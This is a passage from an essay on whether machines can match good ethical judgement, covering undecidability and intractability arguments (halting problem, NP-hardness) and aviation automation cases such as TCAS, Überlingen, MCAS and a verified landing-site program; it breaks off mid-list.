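The language model Delphi learned from sentences labelled with moral verdicts. People also learn from experience. A child who says something cruel may see her friend cry, and may later be the one who is hurt. More importantly, people sometimes reject the examples they grew up with. Many opponents of slavery were raised among people who defended it, and some changed their minds by noticing that slavery conflicted with other things they believed.

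Talat and colleagues think a model like Delphi can't do this, because it can only reproduce the opinions of the people who supplied its data. This is slightly too strong. The data contains those people's ideals as well as their prejudices, and a model may learn an ideal well enough to apply it where they did not. The change from "have the right" to "should have the right" is a small sign of this. A large language model is also trained on reformers' arguments, so it could in principle produce criticism of the majority.

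Training a program on the labels of a prejudiced majority penalises it more for giving a fair verdict than for repeating the prejudice. If the program gives the fair verdict anyway, an accuracy test based on the same labels counts it as a mistake. Researchers can discover that the program was right and the label was wrong only by judging the case themselves.

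## What computability and complexity theory show

A better program might avoid the mistakes that Delphi and earlier programs made. But mathematicians have proved that, for some classes of questions, no program can answer every question correctly. If ethical questions formed such a class, the matching claim would be false however much the technology improved.

A class of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every one of them correctly. A problem is *intractable* if an algorithm can solve it in principle, but every such algorithm needs time or memory that grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. Computability theory studies undecidability, and complexity theory studies intractability.

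### The halting problem

Some programs run forever. A program that starts at 0, keeps adding 2 and stops when it reaches exactly 100 will finish almost at once. If the target is 101 instead, it will never stop. Other cases are much harder to determine. It is easy to write a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Proving whether that program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

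The halting problem asks for one algorithm that can take any program, with any input, and correctly answer whether the program will eventually stop. Just running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow or never. Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists:

1. Suppose there is an algorithm, Checker, that always answers correctly.
2. Use it to build another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
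3. If Checker's answer is "yes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Contrary stops, Checker must have answered "no", which was wrong.
5. If Contrary never stops, Checker must have answered "yes", which was also wrong.
6. So no algorithm can do what Checker is supposed to do.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it stops. It is still possible to be right about a particular program, or about large groups of them. For example, a program with no loops always stops.

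A more general argument shows that if the number of possible cases is unlimited, most ways of labelling them "right" or "wrong" are undecidable, meaning that no program can reproduce them. Every program is a finite text, so all possible programs fit into one numbered list, but no such list can include every way of labelling the cases. Most of the undecidable labellings are also completely patternless, and nobody could learn or teach them. The argument gives no reason to think that a good judge's verdicts are undecidable.

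### A guard, an engineer and a railway switch

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use the halting problem to construct a moral decision that no algorithm can always get right. They first present three stories about a runaway trolley. In one, the trolley will injure people whichever track it takes, so no choice is clearly right. In another, a guard can stop a villain from sending the trolley towards some workers only by shooting her, but she is about to change her mind. In the third, she is already pulling the lever, and the guard does not know that the switch has rusted solid. A person or a robot could easily make the wrong choice in these situations.

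The fourth story removes these difficulties. The villain, who says she has reformed, is now the engineer who wrote the software for a new automatic switch. She delivers it in person with the complete source code. A robot guard must find out whether any sequence of signals would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working. The guard must eventually release her to install the software if it is harmless, and must keep her in custody if it is malicious. One choice is right, and the code contains all the information needed to identify it.

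The engineer even promises that her software always responds quickly, so the guard need not worry about endless loops. This doesn't help. Take any program B, and suppose that the switching software works like this:

- Measure the length of the incoming signal, and run B for that number of steps.
- If B has stopped by then, send the train onto the closed track. Otherwise, send it along the safe one.

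The software responds quickly to every signal because it runs program B for only a limited number of steps. But some signal will cause a disaster if and only if B eventually stops. A guard that was always right about such software would solve the halting problem, which no computable procedure can do. Any robot guard must therefore sometimes release a saboteur, hold an innocent engineer, or never reach a decision.

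The moral part of this decision is simple. The robot should release the engineer if her software is harmless and hold her if it is not, and it could apply that rule once it knew whether the software was harmless. That factual question is the undecidable part, and even a person with perfect moral judgement would need the answer to it.

Englert and colleagues do not claim that a human guard would do better. This matters because the matching claim compares a machine with a good judge, who does not know everything. If people cannot always tell whether software is harmless either, a good judge will act on the evidence she has, and the proof does not rule out a program that does the same.

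### Deciding which way to err

One response to the evidence is to accept only software with a proof of safety. Englert and colleagues recommend something similar for intelligent machines in general. Manufacturers would have to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Finding such a proof may require ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical and always finishes.

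A guard that followed this rule would always reach a decision, but it would reject some harmless software because nobody had proved it harmless. In the story, this means locking up an innocent engineer, though only because the story ties her freedom to the verdict on her software. A sensible guard would release her and leave the switch unused.

The halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory, and the controller of a real switch has limited memory. A controller with 30 bits of memory has about a billion possible states, and a computer could check them all to see whether any leads to a disaster. With one kilobyte of memory, the number of states has 2,467 digits. Whether any of them leads to a disaster is still decidable, but checking every state would take far too long.

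The better way to err also depends on the situation. In a military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of some self-driving vehicles, causing crashes that kill hundreds of people. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, read their code, and are supposed to use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious. A drone that spared only vehicles with provably safe software would kill the passengers of many harmless ones. Holding fire unless the drone can show that the code is malicious seems better, although some dangerous vehicles would then get through. If the drones always reach a decision, the theorem guarantees some mistakes, but it does not determine which kind to prefer. The designers can make that ethical judgement in advance.

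Englert and colleagues oppose autonomous weapons and worry that a government might use the theorem to excuse its machines' war crimes as provably unavoidable. This would be a poor excuse if the government had chosen a default that made those crimes likely.

### Passamonti's drone

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) makes the stronger claim that the halting problem prevents some machines from being moral agents at all. His claim covers only those explicit ethical agents (Moor's term) that learn their principles from examples.

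According to Passamonti, an agent facing a moral question must find out whether a possible act has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether the act is consistent with the agent's earlier commitments. He imagines a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After the drone decides to strike an air base, civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields. The drone now has to reconsider, but if its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike it has already chosen and kill the civilians without having decided to.

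To rule this out, engineers might want a "Moral Checking Machine" that could determine in advance whether the drone would reach a new decision. Passamonti argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. He accepts that the drone may decide perfectly well in many cases, but he thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances. Because nobody can guarantee that the drone will, he concludes that it is not a moral agent.

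The halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program, but the engineers need only one that works for this drone. Many programs are easy to prove will halt, and trained neural networks are usually among them. A standard network performs a fixed number of calculations and then produces an output, whatever the input. A language model repeats this process for each word and could in principle continue indefinitely, but developers can set a maximum length.

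Passamonti stresses that people cannot read the principles such a system has learned. This is a good reason to worry about what it will decide, but not that it will fail to decide. Systems that reason in logic from written principles are more at risk of never reaching a decision. Turing and Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every formula in the standard logic of "all" and "some", whether it is valid. A theorem prover may therefore search forever for a proof that does not exist.

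Engineers can give either kind of system a time limit. For example, the drone could abort the mission if it has not reached a new verdict within two seconds. Passamonti's drone is dangerous because its default is to strike, and its designers could choose a different default.

A time limit guarantees an outcome, though not necessarily a good one. Passamonti might object that a drone using a default has not really decided, but people also rely on defaults. A nurse who can't choose between two patients may follow a standing instruction to draw lots, and people still consider her a moral agent.

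### Whether people are exempt

Passamonti claims, without argument, that a human operator would always make a new decision, even if only to carry on. But people freeze, or put decisions off until it is too late. If moral agents must be certain to decide in every situation, there may be no moral agents.

The philosopher John Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that people can do something no machine can. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of elementary arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. Lucas and Penrose claimed that a person can find such a statement for any given system and see that it is true, so the human mind can't be a system of this kind. The standard reply is that the person can see this only if they know the system is consistent. Otherwise, they can prove only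 that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. Nobody has shown that people can always tell whether a complicated system is consistent, and a system that described all of a person's reasoning would be very complicated. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about arithmetic, someone would still have to show that good moral judgement depends on the same ability.

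### Choosing among sixty options

Few moral decisions depend on predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Many involve choosing among a large number of options, and the difficulty is the time needed to compare them. Suppose a council can fund any combination of 30 projects, including a hospice, a library and a bus route. If the value of each project does not depend on the others, the council can consider each one once and approve those that do more good than harm. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of projects.

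But the bus route may be worth more if it takes visitors to the hospice, and a second library in the same street may add very little. The council then has to compare combinations of projects. Two projects have three possible combinations, three have seven, and *n* have 2ⁿ − 1. Thirty projects have 1,073,741,823, which would take 34 years to consider at one a second. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, makes the same point in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* with a salad bar, where pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes are delicious separately but disgusting together.

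| Options | Pairs of options | All combinations | Time for all combinations at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 | About a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,823 | About 1 second |
| 50 | 1,225 | About 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
| 60 | 1,770 | About 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |
| 70 | 2,415 | About 1,200 billion billion | 37,000 years |

The preprint of Stenseke's paper gives 37 billion years for 60 options, but that is at a rate of one combination per second.

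The number of pairs grows *polynomially*, or no faster than some fixed power of *n*, in this case *n*². The number of combinations grows *exponentially*, because each new project roughly doubles it. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Faster computers help little with exponential growth, since a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more projects in the same time.

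The numbers grow even faster if order matters. A doctor who can use one or more of ten treatments has 1,023 combinations to consider, but 9,864,100 possible ordered plans.

For many problems, computer scientists doubt that any method is fast, even one that avoids trying every combination. Suppose a council wants a set of projects that costs exactly £10 million. Anyone can check a proposed set by adding up the costs, but finding one that works may be much harder. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Researchers have identified many NP-hard problems but haven't found a fast method for any of them. Most believe there isn't one, though this remains a conjecture.

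### Consequences, duties and virtues

Stenseke examines what a machine would have to calculate to follow consequentialism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics. A consequentialist program can easily choose the best single act if it already knows how good every outcome would be. Choosing the best plan is intractable when the acts in it can affect each other's value.

Predicting the outcomes is difficult too. Programs often do this with a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one event depends on others. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed, whether a trolley is running out of control and whether anyone pulls the lever. These have only 256 combinations, so a computer could handle this network easily. But in general, calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, and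 so is approximating them. The calculation is much quicker when the events form a simple chain, with each depending only on the one before.

The world may also change while the program is computing. In Stenseke's example, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and the manager has to keep deciding which children to watch while the others may be getting into mischief. Finding the best policy for this type of problem is intractable, and so is finding one guaranteed to come close. If an agent can observe only part of its situation and has to plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable.

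Following rules seems to take less computation, and sometimes it does. Stenseke cites a study by Lindner and colleagues, who found that a program can quickly check whether a plan breaks a duty-based rule, while checking it against utilitarianism is intractable. Some versions of the Golden Rule are also manageable. Checking two possible acts against five preferences for each of 8 billion people would take 80 billion steps, which a fast computer could complete in a minute or two, though finding out everyone's preferences would take much longer.

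Rules take a lot of computation when the machine has to find the ones that would be best if everybody followed them. Game theorists study equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Traffic lights can create one, because a driver facing a red light has no reason to go when the cross traffic has a green. A program can find an equilibrium of this kind in polynomial time, but finding the one with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard for nearly every type of many-player game with a compact description. Formal logics of obligation raise similar problems, since reasoning in some of them is undecidable and one that stays tractable can express only fairly simple statements.

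For virtue ethics, Stenseke looks at the cost of learning. Even when a program has enough examples, finding a rule that fits them may be intractable. Suppose a judge calls an act wrong if it breaks a promise and harms someone, or if it deceives someone and makes a profit. With many possible features to choose from, finding a rule of this form is NP-hard. But the judge's rule gives the same verdicts as one that calls an act wrong when it meets all four of these conditions:

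- It breaks a promise or deceives someone.
- It breaks a promise or makes a profit.
- It harms someone or deceives someone.
- It harms someone or makes a profit.

A program can learn rules of this second form quickly. It starts with every possible "or" condition and, for each act the judge called wrong, crosses out the conditions that the act fails to meet. This supports the matching claim, because a program may be able to learn a judge's verdicts easily even when it is intractable to find her principle in the form she would state it.

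### Whether perfection is the right test

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that developers should aim for the best machines possible with limited resources. The conclusion is convincing if a perfect machine has to find the best answer to every moral problem within a practical amount of time. But it does not refute the matching claim, since good judges are not perfect in this sense either.

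The results also apply to people if human thinking is a form of computation. Stenseke develops this idea in his Moral Tractability Thesis, which applies complexity theory to human morality. If people's moral thinking has to be tractable, it is unreasonable to expect them to solve every problem that a moral theory sets. Psychologists could also rule out explanations of moral judgement that require intractable calculations.

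A utilitarian can reply that the greatest total benefit is a standard of rightness, not a decision procedure, as Bales argued. Stenseke asks what use a moral theory is if it cannot guide decisions, but people can still use a standard to choose a procedure. The results also add to the case against the view that making an ethical judgement means calculating the best possible plan, since nobody could finish that calculation for sixty interacting options.

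### Good-enough answers

An NP-hard problem can be easy in most cases that arise in practice. Suppose the council has 60 projects and £10 million to spend, and this time the benefits of the projects add up. Finding the best set it can afford is still NP-hard. But if every cost is a whole number of thousands of pounds, there are only 10,000 possible amounts to spend. A program can keep a table of the greatest benefit the council could get for each amount, and update it as it considers each project. This gives an exact answer in about 600,000 steps, which a computer can do in well under a second. The method becomes impractical only if the costs have so many digits that the table is enormous.

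If an exact answer takes too long, an approximate one may do. The council could approve projects in descending order of benefit per pound until it reached one it could not afford. If the most beneficial single project within its budget would produce more benefit than all of these together, it could choose that project instead. This method guarantees at least half of the greatest possible benefit, and often achieves much more.

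Stenseke points out that someone must still decide how close to the best answer is close enough. If the council's projects save lives, an algorithm guaranteed to achieve at least half the best result could save 50 people when it was possible to save 100. Some moral theories require only that an act be permissible, not that it be the best, but people then have to decide what is permissible. Complexity theory can show how much more computation greater accuracy requires, but not whether the greater accuracy justifies the extra computation.

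A polynomial-time method may also be too slow. Perrier (2021), in *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability*, distinguishes between whether an algorithm is efficient in theory and whether it can finish in the time available. Software that needed an hour to choose the best hospital for a patient with a severed artery would be useless, however slowly its running time grew with the number of hospitals. Perrier thinks that people who regulate algorithms will inevitably rely on heuristics, which are quick methods that usually work but aren't guaranteed to.

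People rely on heuristics as well. In negotiations, for example, each side may try to work out what the other believes about its own beliefs, and so on without end. Camerer and colleagues, whom Stenseke cites, found that people in a range of games reasoned on average only about one and a half steps into this sequence. In other experiments, in which the players were computer programs, reasoning beyond the second step brought little further advantage in some settings.

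Stenseke warns that people may keep a moral heuristic because it has worked before, without finding out whether another would work better. A machine that learned such heuristics from people would inherit this problem, although it might be able to test more alternatives than they could.

Limited computing power can make cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose they know they will play exactly 100 rounds. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, since there is no future cooperation to protect. They can both work this out, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the 99th round, or the 98th, and so on back to the first. In 1985 the mathematician Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation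 can be stable if the players have too little memory to count to the final round.

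## What aircraft automation already decides

Two airliners on a collision course may be half a minute from impact, which is too little time for anyone to search for the best manoeuvre. For more than thirty years, onboard computers have suggested one that is good enough. Other aircraft systems now also act to save lives, sometimes without waiting for the pilot. How much ethical judgement these systems contain depends on what each one decides, what rule it follows, and who made the value judgement behind that rule.

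### Climb or descend

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. In simplified form:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners 6.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 730 knots have about 32 seconds before they meet. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the warning thresholds for TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both computers pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher identity code switches. Each crew should reach a vertical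 speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without first asking air traffic control.

TCAS's calculations don't include the number of people on each aircraft, which is irrelevant because a successful manoeuvre saves everyone. Its designers had to decide how many false alarms to accept in return for earlier warnings, and they revised the system in the 1990s partly to reduce unnecessary advisories. They also suppressed advisories below roughly 1,000 feet, where a false one could disrupt a landing. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew had received a traffic warning some 20 seconds earlier, but TCAS could not issue an instruction to climb at that height.

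### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two were flying towards the same point over southern Germany at the same height. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, with his main telephone line and his visual collision alert out of service. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's automatic collision avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

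The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but was told that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended. The Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller missed the report because another aircraft called at the same moment. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, concluded in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS advisories should also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The two procedures were dangerous in combination, although each was sensible on its own.

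There was no clear ranking of air traffic control and TCAS instructions. The Tupolev's manual described obeying air traffic control as the most important safeguard, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator followed American guidance, which put TCAS first. According to the FAA, investigators found that each crew had followed the procedures it was trained to use.

The same conflict had nearly caused a worse disaster in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 with more than 400 people on board to descend. The crew followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory, while the other aircraft descended as its own advisory required. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people.

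After the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to give advisories from the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) priority over controllers' instructions. International procedures now tell pilots to follow an advisory even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. People settled the conflict by adding a rule, which is evidence that such decisions can be codified, although the crew must still judge whether the exception applies.

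### Limits on the pilot

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements. In normal operation, they prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 g (two and a half times the normal force of gravity), however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing designed its 777 so that the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them.

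A pilot about to hit a mountain might want to risk overloading the wings, while a panicking pilot might break them for no reason. Airbus and Boeing faced the same physics but disagreed about which mistake to guard against and whether the pilot or the automation should have final authority. Each company decided this years before any particular emergency.

A sound rule can still do harm if it is applied to false information. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight computers wrong data about the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The computers twice pushed the nose down in level flight, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew.

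### Why preventing a crash comes third

The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter. It compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain and continually calculates whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. At the last safe moment it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can override it.

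The developers ranked the system's main requirements in this order: do no harm, avoid impeding the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes third because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unnecessary recovery could ruin an attack or send the aircraft towards another one. Pilots who stopped trusting the system might also switch it off and lose its protection. Ranking collisions third may therefore prevent more of them, much as a utilitarian may do more good by following rules than by calculating.

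The system entered service in 2014. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived at supersonic speed until the system pulled it out of the dive. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

### Emergency Autoland

The electronics company Garmin makes a system that can land a small aircraft when the pilot no longer can. The FAA first approved it in 2020. A passenger can activate the system by pressing a button, or it activates itself if the pilot stops responding. It compares the runways within reach based on their length, the weather, the terrain and the remaining fuel. It then announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine.

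In December 2025, Garmin confirmed the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency. A twin-engined King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver. The operator said that the two pilots, the only people on board, had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave the system in control. The landing is good evidence that Autoland works outside tests, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had been able to intervene.

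Choosing a runway involves trade-offs, since the nearest one may be short or have a strong crosswind. Garmin's engineers decided how to make these trade-offs. They also decided that the aircraft should land and leave controllers to move other traffic out of its way.

### MCAS

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how it handled near a stall. The company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane feel like earlier 737s. MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. The original version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

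In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The most important value judgement concerned acceptable risk. Certification guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one less than once in a billion. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds. American investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. Boeing had also not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

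The original MCAS followed its rule exactly, so nothing in the system could have revealed that the rule was bad. The redesigned version compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

### The argument from the safety record

Defenders of computable ethics can point out that these machines already take life-and-death actions, often better than people do. Some can pull an aircraft out of a dive when the pilot is unconscious. Investigators have not recorded a collision between two airliners whose crews both followed their TCAS advisories. In Airbus's accident statistics, the generation of jets with envelope protection has less than half the previous generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents.

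These figures support the matching claim for a narrow range of cases. A good judge with the same information and reaction speed would usually want the same manoeuvre. The Airbus comparison is weaker than it looks, because newer jets also have better instruments and their pilots are better trained. Automation has also failed, and MCAS alone contributed to many times more deaths than the F-16's system has prevented.

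Aviation is also an unusually favourable case for automating decisions. Everyone on both aircraft wants to avoid a collision, and anyone can see afterwards whether they did. Moor would say the decision has a clear standard of success. A program that meets this standard may not help decide what to do when a patient refuses treatment.

### Judging in advance

The main counter-argument is that the designers made the ethical judgements and the machine only executes them. Airbus decided that its pilots should not be able to overload the wings, and the F-16's developers decided that a needless recovery was worse than a missed one. In Moor's terms, such systems are implicit ethical agents.

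No designer foresaw the student pilot's dive, so the system had to calculate from the speed, height and terrain when to act. Everything it calculated was a matter of fact. Its developers had already decided what it should do once the facts were known, just as New York's task force had decided, before any patient arrived, who should get a ventilator.

The safety record is still relevant despite this counter-argument, but it shows less than it first appears to. If designers can write down in advance what a good pilot would want in thousands of unforeseen situations, that part of good judgement can be codified. However, none of these systems has to compare one person's life with another's, or with anything else of great value. A situation where every option breaks some principle would be a harder test.

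### The least bad landing site

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a program called Ethan that controls a simulated unmanned aircraft. Ethan normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If those plans run out or fail, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might break, and Ethan picks the least bad one.

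In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. Each principle has a numerical rank, and breaking one with a higher number is worse.

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | Collision with people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
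| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The program first compares the worst item for each site. The field with people has a 5, so the program rejects it. The other two sites both have a 4, so the program compares their next-worst items, a 3 and a 2, and chooses the road, which has the 2.

Adding up the ranks would also favour the road, with a total of 6. But if the road were blocked, the totals would be 10 for the power lines and 7 for the people, and the aircraft would land among the people. Ethan's rule prevents any number of lesser harms from outweighing a greater one. The "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed for military systems instead vetoes forbidden actions. If every landing breaks a rule, a veto alone cannot determine where to land.

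Ethan's rule is seriously limited because it accounts for whether a plan might break a principle, but not how badly or how probably. Hitting one person counts the same as hitting fifty. If the planner flagged a one-in-a-million risk to a single walker, the program would instead choose a plan that was certain to damage a power station.

### What the proof covered

Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which a computer explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. They applied it to a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the unmanned aircraft's turns. They proved that whenever the program chose a plan that broke a principle, every plan it had not yet tried broke one at least as serious. Checking each property across 54 states took 21 to 25 seconds. The team published a fuller version in 2016,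 and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that verifying four of its properties took four days. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers complete formal verification of whole, complex systems unrealistic, partly because some components do not use symbolic reasoning.

The proof guarantees that the program obeys its ranking. It assumes that the ranking is right, that the designers know every type of situation the aircraft can be in, and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. It also relies on the planner's labels. The researchers wrote the planners by hand for each scenario, so the program never had to detect the people in the field. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, acknowledge that the case studies for several such systems either use very simple methods to interpret the situation or supply the information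 directly.

A detail in the original paper shows that the proof doesn't establish whether the ranking is sensible. In a third scenario, the brakes fail as the unmanned aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, with runway lights to the left and a member of the airport staff to the right. The program turns left. The paper's text gives damage to the unmanned aircraft the lowest rank, 1, and hitting the manned aircraft the highest, 4, but the printed code reverses the numbers. This is presumably a slip, since the program made the sensible choice. But a program that applied the paper's rule to the printed numbers would continue straight into the manned aircraft, and a proof that it obeyed its ranking would still succeed.

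Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that choosing a ranking by asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

### What developers of pilotless aircraft say

Companies developing pilotless air taxis have mostly tried to prevent such choices from arising. When the magazine Flying interviewed several developers in about 2022, Luuk van Dijk, founder of the Swiss company Daedalean, said that no aircraft should have to choose whom to kill each time it lands. He thought that a machine could keep an emergency plan ready throughout the flight, whereas a human pilot has to work through a checklist after something has gone wrong.

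Jonathan Lovegren, head of autonomy at the American company Wisk, described "a foundational, deterministic, rule-based approach to flight", similar to an existing autopilot. The aircraft would deal with immediate dangers while a person on the ground monitored the flight and directed where it went. This approach turns the counter-argument from advance judgement into an engineering policy, since engineers decide on the responses beforehand and a person remains available for situations those responses don't cover.

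Planning ahead makes terrible choices rarer, but planners still have to rank the places where a failing aircraft might come down. Michael Fisher, one of Ethan's designers, gave Flying magazine the example of an aircraft that must choose between a car park beside a school, a field of animals and an empty road. If human life ranks above animal life, and animal life above property, the aircraft chooses the road. The magazine pointed out that a school bus might then appear on the road.

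### What aviation professionals accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 respondents to the three-week survey, which closed in January 2024. Most had more than ten years' experience, and about three-quarters worked directly with AI. EASA recruited them through its own AI community and online channels, so they may not be typical of the industry.

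On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint, respondents' ratings averaged 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust. However, 171 respondents (74%) rejected at least one of the eight uses. Allocating airlines to airport terminals got the best overall rating, and a system that took over air traffic controllers' work and left them out of practice got the worst.

The case closest to the systems on today's aircraft was an automatic go-around, in which the aircraft abandons a landing and climbs away. The imagined system had learned from earlier flights to recognise approaches that were likely to fail. It would sound a warning and start the climb itself, though the pilot could override it. Of the 188 people who answered whether they would accept the system, 50% said yes, 34% said no, and the rest had no opinion.

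The objectors most often explained their refusals by calling for human oversight, in 49 comments. Another 35 comments concerned accountability, and 18 mentioned threats to safety. One respondent thought that a pilot might wisely continue an approach after exceeding a limit, for reasons the system could not detect. Another asked how anyone could teach an AI the fear of dying that makes a pilot try as hard as possible to save everyone.

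The first objection is stronger, because a system can try every available manoeuvre without being afraid, but it cannot respond to a fact that its sensors and training data leave out. The go-around system also makes it harder to say who judged in advance. Its designers would choose the threshold for acting, but it would have learned what a failing approach looks like from the decisions of many earlier pilots, who were not trying to write a rule.

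The survey treated AI systems as tools and included no question on whether they could be moral agents. Berlenga reports that respondents held the deploying organisation most responsible for a system's actions in critical situations, and the user least responsible. EASA said it would use the findings in its guidance and rules on trustworthy AI. In November 2025 it published its first detailed regulatory proposal on the subject for consultation, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them.

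## When pilots must depart from procedure

One respondent to EASA's survey thought that a pilot might wisely continue an approach after exceeding a limit. The law allows pilots to make this kind of decision in an emergency. In the US, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) covers emergencies in flight that require immediate action. The pilot in command may then deviate from any of the general flying rules in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires.

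The eCFR's *Flight Operations* gives the captains of scheduled airliners broader power to take any action they consider necessary, and to depart from prescribed procedures and weather limits in the interests of safety. The 2005 edition of the International Civil Aviation Organization's *Rules of the Air* similarly lets a pilot depart from the rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety".

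Pilots who depart from procedure must account for it afterwards. An American airline captain must send a written report of the deviation within ten days of returning to base. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from a controller's clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance.

### Two readings of the emergency clause

A follower of McDowell could read these clauses as an admission that good judgement can't be codified. The drafters knew that obeying the rules would sometimes be wrong but could not say when, so they left the decision to the pilot. Aristotle likewise left such cases to a judge, who should decide as the legislator would have.

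A defender of codification can reply that the clause is itself a rule. "Keep to your assigned height" has become "Keep to your assigned height unless an emergency requires otherwise", which is longer but still finite, and people can state and apply it. On this reading, a pilot who uses the clause correctly has not broken the rules.

We can test the second reading by trying to program it:

1. If there is no emergency requiring immediate action, obey every rule.
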